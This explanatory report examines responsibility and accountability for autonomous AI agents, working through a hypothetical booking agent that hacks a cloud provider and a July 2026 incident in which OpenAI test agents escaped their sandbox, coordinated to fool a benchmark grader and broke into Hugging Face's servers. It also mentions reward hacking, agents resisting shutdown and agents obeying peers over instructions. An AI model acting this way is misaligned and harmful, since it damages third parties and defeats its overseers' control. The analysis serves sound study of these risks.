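# Accountability for the actions of autonomous AI agents, and the divergence of their goals from human aims

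## What responsibility, accountability and alignment mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person approving each step. Businesses use agents to write software and answer customers, and private users have them book restaurants and sort mail. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, and some of these actions cause damage, as when a coding agent deleted a company's production database. Alignment concerns whether an agent will behave well, and accountability concerns who answers for its behavior when it does not. People often confuse the two questions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, insists on separating them because a good answer to one does little to answer the other.

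*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent causes harm while making an ordinary booking. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew up the discussion paper with a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. In the case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent that Company Y offers to the public. She keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document on the servers of a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent access to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack prolongs the outage and Z loses money. Other people's files also become public, and some of those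 people fall victim to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning, which the model generates before it acts, classed the hack as a high-impact step that needed Alice's permission, but the agent went ahead without it because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Alice is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. She is also its user, since she set the task. Company Y is the deployer, which put the agent into use, and the developer is whoever built the model inside it. The hack was an unsanctioned action, meaning that no principal ordered it, approved it or would have approved it.

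Tighter instructions would help, but they would not solve the problem. An agent is useful because its principal can leave the steps open, and an agent that chooses its own steps can choose bad ones. A driverless taxi would be no use to a passenger who had to specify every turn of the wheel. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to buy a film ticket and, with no further prompting, checks what is showing, reads the reviews, weighs the user's past choices and pays.

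### The parties behind an agent

IMDA sorts the parties by what each of them can control. The model developer chooses the training data and the training process, runs safety tests and builds limits into the model. The tool maker supplies the layer that turns the model's choices into clicks and keystrokes. In Alice's case this layer worked as designed, carrying out each step of the break-in. Company Y wrote the agent's standing instructions, picked its tools and decided when the product would stop for human approval. (IMDA calls Y a "system provider" and reserves "deployer" for businesses that use agents in their own operations. Here "deployer" covers both.) Alice chose the task, wrote the safeguard and could in theory have watched the agent all night. Outsiders, here Z and the people whose files leaked, have almost no control over the agent and bear the losses. One organisation can have several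 of these roles, as when a developer offers its own agent directly to consumers.

The developer has the most influence over how the model behaves but knows the least about how people will use it. Parties further along this chain know more about the use but have less influence over the model, down to Alice, who knows exactly what she wants the agent for but cannot change the model. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility.

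### Five things "responsible" can mean

Someone who asks who was responsible for the break-in could be asking any of five things.

*Causal responsibility* means having brought an outcome about. The agent is causally responsible for what it does, and so, more remotely, is everyone whose choices led up to it. But causing an outcome is not enough to make someone blameworthy. The entry *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. A young child can cause harm without being morally responsible in any sense.

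*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which a human and an AI system both intended a harm. Participants gave the human more of the causal responsibility, even if the human was further back in the chain of events. When both parties were components of an AI system, participants gave more to the component nearer the outcome. In the first case, blame seems to have influenced a judgement that was supposed to be about causes, which is a reason to be careful with claims such as "the AI did it" or "the company did it".

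*Blameworthiness* means being an appropriate target of blame. Alice is a poor candidate because she told the agent to ask first. Company Y is a better candidate if it skipped its safety tests, but not an obvious one if it ran them properly.

*Answerability* means having to give the people affected reasons for what happened. Philosophers use the word in several ways, but the version that matters most for agents is a strict one that does not depend on fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that a principal has to answer for what her agent does because she had an opportunity to take precautions. On this view, Alice may well owe Z an account of what she authorised, what limits she set and why she expected them to hold, even if she did nothing wrong.

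The *duty to repair* is the duty to put things right, for instance by compensating the people whose data leaked. It too can fall on someone who is not to blame. IMDA's working group discussed a scheme in which one firm, perhaps the one with the most money, would pay the victims first and recover the money from the other firms later.

*Legal liability* is a duty, enforceable by a court, to pay for harm or suffer a penalty for it. The liable party is often, but not always, the one to blame. For example, Company Y's terms of use make users responsible for whatever the agent does. If those terms held up in court, which is far from certain, Alice would bear much of the legal risk, even though she had less power than Y or the developer to prevent the hack.

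So it could be true at the same time that the agent caused the break-in, Alice has to explain it, Company Y pays for it and nobody is to blame.

From here on, accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone with the power to judge it and impose consequences. That power distinguishes accountability from answerability. An employee who had broken into Z's servers would have faced a manager and perhaps a judge, and would have known this beforehand. The agent had no job or reputation to lose. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry", because the consequences fall on people and institutions and not on the system that chose the action.

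### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The *control condition* requires that the person had adequate control over what they did. The *knowledge condition* requires that they were aware of what they were doing and its possible consequences or, on weaker readings, that they could have been.

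In the entry's example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he had control but lacked knowledge, and he seems to have an excuse. The excuse is much weaker if he didn't bother to read a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. A deployer that never tests its agent is in much the same position as John if he left the sign unread.

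Some philosophers think John is responsible only if he believed that this particular kind of harm, a broken arm, could result. Others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. The dispute matters for AI agents because a user may receive only a general warning. Company Y's terms warned Alice that the agent might take unexpected actions, but nothing warned her of a break-in. On the stricter view, she is not responsible for it. The loosest view cannot be right either, because it implies that anyone who has clicked through a disclaimer has foreseen nearly everything.

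*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two versions of the control and knowledge conditions, one for intentional wrongs and one for negligence. For intentional wrongs, control means a free and voluntary choice, and knowledge means actual awareness of the facts. For negligence, a party meets the control condition by causing the damage, and the knowledge condition depends on what the party could reasonably have foreseen and avoided.

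No human in Alice's story meets the intention version, because nobody chose the break-in or knew about it. The negligence version could apply to a developer that knew its model tended to skip requests for permission and didn't say so, or to Company Y if it never checked. But IMDA's working group accepted that the break-in might have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. Philosophers disagree about whether such a case leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

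### Three ways for goals to diverge

Two other concepts, alignment and goal divergence, help explain why an agent would break into a server to book a class. Alignment is how well an AI system's aims fit what people intend or value. Goal divergence is a difference between what an agent pursues and either what its principal intends or what people would morally endorse. It can arise in at least three ways.

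Developers can specify the objective badly. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that learned to crash repeatedly into point-giving objects because this scored more than finishing the race.

Training can also produce a goal that fits the training cases but not others. Suppose that in every booking an assistant practised on, a permitted route was open and was also the quickest. "Get the booking" and "get the booking by permitted means" would then lead to the same behaviour. Even if the reward included a penalty for break-ins, the penalty would never have been applied. The developer could not tell from the assistant's behaviour which goal it had learned until the permitted route was closed.

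An agent can also adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless task. Chai and Railton mention agents that protect themselves against being switched off because they could not finish their work if they were off.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. Gabriel and colleagues describe an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to remove it by rewriting the code. Removing the limit was a subgoal, but a better-stated objective might have ruled it out. The break-in at Z was also a subgoal, a means of getting at Alice's details, and we cannot tell from the story whether a poor objective or a badly learned goal allowed it.

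An AI agent can depart from its instructions without having selfish interests. Economists developed principal-agent theory for people, whose own interests can be brought into line with the principal's through pay and penalties. Baum and colleagues use the theory's vocabulary without assuming that the agent has such interests. In their account, an AI agent may simply have inherited or developed dispositions that depart from its instructions. They also point to a second, perhaps more practical difference. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why a rule matters and correct them if they do not, but a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change the underlying disposition.

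### When the principal is wrong

Alice's agent is easy to condemn because it disobeyed her. The case is slightly misleading, though, because what Alice wanted happened to coincide with what most people would morally endorse, and neither included hacking Z.

If Alice were instead awake at midnight and told the agent to break in, an agent that obeyed would be perfectly aligned with its principal's wishes, but Z would be no better off. Only this version of the case shows why "what the principal wants" and "morally endorsed goals", the aims people would support after moral reflection, have to be separate standards.

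Chai and Railton stress that designers and users can have malicious purposes, and that capable agents wholly under the control of such people would not make the world safer. They draw a comparison with children, who from the age of three or four begin to resist adult requests that seem to them harmful or unfair. A child who obeyed every adult would not be a safe child. They would therefore align agents with core principles that many cultures share, such as limits on harm, coercion and deception. Gabriel and colleagues take a similar position but start with a simpler rule, that an agent should not be allowed to do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. That rule would forbid both versions of the break-in. Because it gives no guidance where no law applies, they also want agents to follow social norms and support the user's well-being.

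The drawback is that such an agent sometimes overrules its principal. Alice's original agent did this when it set aside her instruction to ask first, because the class might fill up. Chai and Railton acknowledge that greater independence brings greater risk, since AI agents lack the social dispositions that evolution gave humans. On the question of who picks the principles, they argue that medicine and public safety have reached workable standards without universal agreement. That seems fair, although standards for agents, unlike a medical code, would have to cover almost every field at once.

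### Aligned or not, accountable or not

An agent can be aligned without being accountable, and vice versa. In the demanding sense used here, an agent is aligned if it does what its principal intends and what people would endorse. It is accountable if an identifiable person or organisation has to explain its conduct and can face consequences for it. DeBardeleben, who asks whether consequences reach the acting system itself, would count hardly any current agent as accountable.

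Baum and colleagues give an example of the good case, an agent that handles a research leader's mail under rules she has set in advance and whose logs she inspects afterwards. Gabriel and colleagues use Air Canada as an example of misconduct for which someone is answerable. In November 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the promise. The fit is loose, since the chatbot made a mistake and was not pursuing a goal of its own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses agents with nobody behind them, noting that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. Alice's agent clearly belongs in the bottom row, but its column is harder to settle, because everyone behind it can be identified and found, yet each of them might be able to show that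 they took reasonable care.

| | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | A mail agent keeps to the rules its principal set, and she reviews its logs and answers for it | An agent goes on doing harmless, useful work after its owner has died |
| **Not aligned** | Air Canada's chatbot promises a fare the airline never meant to offer, and a tribunal holds the airline to it | An agent breaks into servers, and its owner is untraceable behind shell companies |

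## A test case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to complete a set of hacking exercises, which did not include attacking Hugging Face. Unlike the thought experiment about Alice's booking, this break-in happened, and OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of it. People who agree on most of the facts still disagree about what went wrong and whose fault it was.

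### The test and the choices behind it

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other route and warned that an agent taking one would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

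Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Training had also reinforced some unwanted behavior. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward.

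OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals". The test also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. The company later found that its commercial setup could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

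OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they used weaknesses in the test environment, some previously unknown, to get around both restrictions.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using such a board, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and closed the holes it had found, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July.

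### From a request for help to a break-in

Late on 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking others for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting on the same improvised board. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would check how they got the flag, so they began looking for a way to fool the grader.

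OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and what they did to Hugging Face gained them nothing.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the rest. Many agents treated Hugging Face as a possible source of records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the grader worked. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and by that afternoon agents were running commands on them. They reached 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some internal data and a large number of credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company later counted about 17,600 actions, most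 of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had also reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected.

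Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. An alert there on 19 July led the company to investigate. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and notified Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

### What the agents wrote about it

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The agreed scope covered what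 the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded. Because there was so much text, AI agents did most of the reading, so the finer counts are approximate.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% quickly joined in, though some may not have stayed long. A share that high makes it hard to blame the attack on a few defective agents.

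The agents also do not appear to have mistaken the attack for part of the exercise. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often described their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended, and found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised an attack on the target server only. Some asked whether taking part was ethical. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The model had written down the relevant facts before it acted, whether or not it can be said to have known them.

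To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
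| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. On a second pass, the system classed the grader as the main motive for around 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for roughly 30. In its account, OpenAI puts more weight on agents trying to look up answers. The two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt could serve either purpose. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, but hoped to find something useful and share it.

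Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on, although the sender had no more authority than it did.

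A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues quote one that called the activity malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes others that left the board on ethical grounds. More often, an agent joined the attack but objected to particular actions. One decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent. Although hundreds of other agents were breaking into the company, a third agent vetoed the possibly misleading email as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get into a system. The agent that had proposed the email complied.

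The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which followed through. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a massive security breach and considered notifying someone, but concluded that there was no user. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority. An employee with such doubts could ordinarily ask a manager, but these agents were running a test designed to proceed without people, and they did not look for a way to reach one. OpenAI has since said that it will reward models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken.

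### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls it the "predictable result" of the company's culture. In DeBardeleben's view, the system was still pursuing the objective it had been given. All three could be right, because OpenAI is addressing who ordered the attack, Bonta who could have seen it coming, and DeBardeleben what the agents were trying to achieve.

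The record supports OpenAI on the narrow point that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled it out. Before it knew whose agents they were, Hugging Face had already concluded that an autonomous system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The orders that did circulate came from other agents. The break-in was therefore an unsanctioned action, as this report uses the term.

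Even if no human directed the attack, a human may still have been responsible for it, and OpenAI does not quite claim otherwise. In the same document, the company concedes that the incident should never have happened, that early signals should have prompted a faster response, and that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all its internal tests. OpenAI's own account of its monitoring suggests that a human could have prevented the attack.

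Bonta's office, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It says OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The strongest support for this claim is the series of warnings OpenAI had before testing resumed on 7 July. By then, people at the company had seen agents reach the internet, use an improvised message board and take over an internal service. The company had also given extremely persistent models a set of tasks that included many they had never solved.

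The strength of this case depends on what OpenAI had to foresee. The case looks strong if it is enough that the company had reason to expect agents to get out and do some kind of damage, but weaker if OpenAI had to expect this particular harm, a mass break-in at another company. Some of the flaws the agents used were unknown to anyone beforehand, and OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. But agents in training had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. That claim needs evidence about the commercial pressures on staff, and the published reports contain little of it, though they do document what staff decided.

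DeBardeleben agrees that human choices "defined the episode", but he objects to the popular description of a model that "went rogue", which he thinks misplaces accountability. The obvious remedy for a model that turned bad is a better model, but if the model kept doing its job after the barriers around it had failed, the question is how an attempt to pass a benchmark came to have real power over another company's systems. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly argues that a system built for ExploitGym is designed to hack into servers and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

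There is good evidence for this too. In its first statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, and 97 of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample had goals involving the grader. But OpenAI wanted to learn whether a model could exploit a particular vulnerability, while the agents sought to be marked as having done so, by whatever means. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers of a task did not intend, and classes the behaviour as misaligned with the assigned tasks. DeBardeleben is right that the agents kept working towards a pass, but a pass obtained by breaking into Hugging Face would not have shown whether they could exploit the vulnerability.

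DeBardeleben writes of a single autonomous agent, but the investigators found hundreds influencing one another. Some gave up even on passing. One agent noted in its reasoning that the job had begun as an exploit challenge and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own results, because the information might help the group. Most of them seem to have believed they had little left to lose. One that still had a very large budget weighed the benefit to the group against its own chances, decided its chances were probably near zero already, and called the sacrifice rational.

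## The view that some actions of AI agents leave no one fairly responsible

OpenAI had warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so in that case there is someone to accuse. Some philosophers think that other harms caused by machines will leave no one to accuse, because every person behind the machine will have a good excuse and the machine itself will be the wrong kind of thing to blame. They argue by elimination, ruling out each candidate in turn, so their argument fails if even one candidate is responsible.

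### Machines that go on learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A manual, or common knowledge in the case of a candle, transfers control from the maker to the user by telling the user what to expect. Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement:

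1. A person is fairly responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. The user of a learning machine lacks this control, because the machine chooses its own actions and no manual can list them in advance.
3. The developer lacks it too, because the machine changes its own rules after delivery, in response to experiences the developer cannot predict.
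4. So some harms leave no person fairly responsible.

Matthias attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine, but he does not discuss blaming it. His gap concerns the people.

One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and steers around ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It falls into a hole. The technician on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct and the vehicle acted on facts it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and missing his meeting costs a lot of money. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the lift's designer could not have removed them all without removing the learning too. Having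 a person check every decision would defeat the purpose, since these machines are most useful where no suitable person is available or quick enough.

Unlike Matthias's machines, most of today's AI agents use a model that the developer finishes training before anyone uses it. But an agent's behaviour still depends heavily on what it comes across. OpenAI's agents spread the plan to attack Hugging Face through their own messages, which no engineer wrote.

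Two of Matthias's footnotes weaken his argument more than he allows. In one, he concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". It is different from the question of what made the lift skip the 34th floor, but the executive probably wants to know whom to complain to, and could reasonably complain to the manufacturer. In the other, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may know how its lifts behave statistically, but thinks this doesn't help because a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. Yet people are often to blame for risks they knew only as statistics. If a company knows that one in a thousand of its kettles will catch fire, few people would excuse it because it couldn't tell which one.

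### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a case in which the machine makes no mistake. An autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who should face trial here:

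1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that makes its own choices can make ones they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders influenced the weapon's choice but did not determine it.
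4. The weapon is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

The third step is the hardest to defend. An officer who orders long-range shelling accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible when they do. If "autonomous" only meant "unpredictable", an officer who sent out Sparrow's aircraft would be responsible in the same way. Sparrow replies that it must mean something more, because people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones. His argument depends heavily on the claim that the aircraft could choose a different target, and he admits that the nature of this "could" remains "somewhat mysterious".

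An army could lock up, damage or destroy a robot, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if we later found out it was innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the commander does not fully control what happens, but the child does not understand enough to be an appropriate target of punishment. Sparrow expects machines to reach this intermediate stage easily, but he has trouble imagining how they would develop far enough beyond it to be appropriate targets of punishment themselves.

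Sparrow did not think the cruise missiles of 2007 raised any new problem. OpenAI's agents are closer to what he had in mind, since they wrote out reasons for their actions and many continued after noting that what they were doing was outside the task. But Sparrow excuses programmers only if they were not negligent, and OpenAI's handling of its early warnings makes it hard to claim that here. Alice's booking agent fits his argument better, at least if every firm behind it took reasonable care.

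Sparrow's conclusion is harder to apply to civilian life. It depends on what an army owes the people it kills, and even in war he tolerates the occasional death for which nobody is responsible. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to find a responsible person. Someone who wanted to ban AI booking agents on similar grounds would have to explain why someone must be responsible for every leaked file, when we accept many other accidents for which nobody is.

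### Compensation, punishment and explanation

Even if Company Y compensates everyone whose files leaked in Alice's case, some victims of identity theft may still feel that something is missing because nobody has been punished. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) treats this lack of punishment as a separate problem from compensation. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian pays compensation and also goes to prison. When a robot causes the injury, there may be nobody to punish, even if someone can pay compensation.

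Compensation is easier to arrange than punishment. A legislature can make companies pay for harm they could not have foreseen, or set up an insurance fund. But on the retributive theory Danaher adopts, people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. Ordinary negligence is not enough. Victims can therefore be compensated even when no one deserves to be punished.

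Danaher argues that people look for someone to punish when an agent causes harm, and that robots will cause more and more harm for which neither they nor their makers deserve punishment. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. As evidence that people want to punish, he cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and studies by Carlsmith and Darley in which people match the punishment to the wrongdoer's blameworthiness. This evidence is mostly about how people treat other people, but he also cites a human tendency to see agency behind events that have none, which suggests that people would see it in robots too.

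Danaher predicts a mismatch between people's desire to punish someone and what their own theory of punishment allows, but he does not conclude that anyone should stop building robots. One danger is that the public will punish an engineer who is convenient to blame but doesn't deserve it. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by trying to discredit the retributive intuitions behind the demand for punishment. If those intuitions are unreliable, the demand might not deserve to be met.

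Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) list in *The Accountability Horizon*. The examples here apply them to AI agents.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | Alice's agent breaks into Z's servers although every party took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | An explanation that the people involved can give one another | A purchasing agent drops a long-standing supplier, and the manager who runs it cannot tell him why |
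| Public accountability | An explanation that officials can give to citizens | An agent at a benefits office stops a payment, and nobody there can justify the decision to the claimant |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to act on them beforehand | Staff see agents using an unauthorised message board and let the test continue |

Matthias and Sparrow describe the culpability gap. The other gaps can exist even when somebody is to blame. For example, staff who ignore a warning leave a gap in active responsibility, and that may be why they deserve blame later. Better records could help the purchasing manager and the benefits office, but they would not make anyone culpable if nobody had done anything wrong.

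### Gaps without machines

A similar problem arose in institutions long before it was raised about robots. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, distinguish this from the philosopher Philip Pettit's "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They think Thompson and Pettit both drew their conclusions too quickly.

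*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) proves a result about what group decisions can and cannot avoid. It counts a person as responsible for an outcome if she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her action contributed to the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. She does not need full control over what happens.

A responsibility void, or gap, can arise even in trivial cases. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither had a choice that made missing the other less likely, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

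Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is split evenly between a male voting theorist, a female voting theorist and a male econometrician, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of the male voting theorist. A member who voted for the woman shares responsibility for hiring a voting theorist but not for hiring a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for the econometrician. Only the chair is responsible for every feature.

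Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure that never produces a void and never fragments responsibility is a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome whatever the others do. A group that wants to share power therefore has to accept that voids or fragmentation can occur.

The theorem shows only that some possible run of the procedure will go wrong in one of these ways, not that every shared decision will. It also leaves out the responsibility of groups as such, and it covers every feature of an outcome, including ones nobody cares about. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, which seems right for AI agents too. If Alice answers for giving her agent access to her file, Company Y for the weak approval step, and the developer for the model's tendency to act without asking permission, responsibility is fragmented but there is no void. The theorem, which also applies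 to committees made up only of people, therefore gives only limited support to the view that nobody is responsible.

Whether there is a responsibility gap can depend on how strictly one reads "could have done otherwise". Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, hold an agent responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm no matter what the others did. Suppose two factories beside a river each dump 20kg of a pollutant at the same moment, when 15kg is enough to kill the fish. Neither factory could have saved the fish alone, so neither is responsible on this definition. Both are responsible on Braham and van Hees's definition, because each could have chosen not to contribute.

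If factory A decides first and dumps its waste, factory B can no longer save the fish, and nobody is responsible for their death in the strict sense. But A is responsible for creating a situation in which nobody would be, since holding back would have made B responsible for any harm that followed. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, and they prove that if each party acts once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level. A company that deploys an agent in a way that leaves nobody responsible for what the agent does seems to be in much the same position as factory A.

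### A theorem about feedback loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim something stronger. They argue that once AI agents in certain groups become autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be acceptable. Their model assigns each member of a group of humans and AI agents a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, and it requires the shares to satisfy four axioms:

1. *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
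2. *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one member has a share above some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into crumbs.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The model also scores each AI agent's autonomy in four ways. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the uncertainty about an agent's beliefs that would remain if one knew its supervisor's beliefs. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs completely determine the agent's and 1 if the two are independent. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent takes an action its supervisor would not approve. Evaluative autonomy is the distance between the agent's preferences over outcomes and the supervisor's, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Social autonomy is, roughly,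 the fraction of an agent's messages that it sends on its own initiative.

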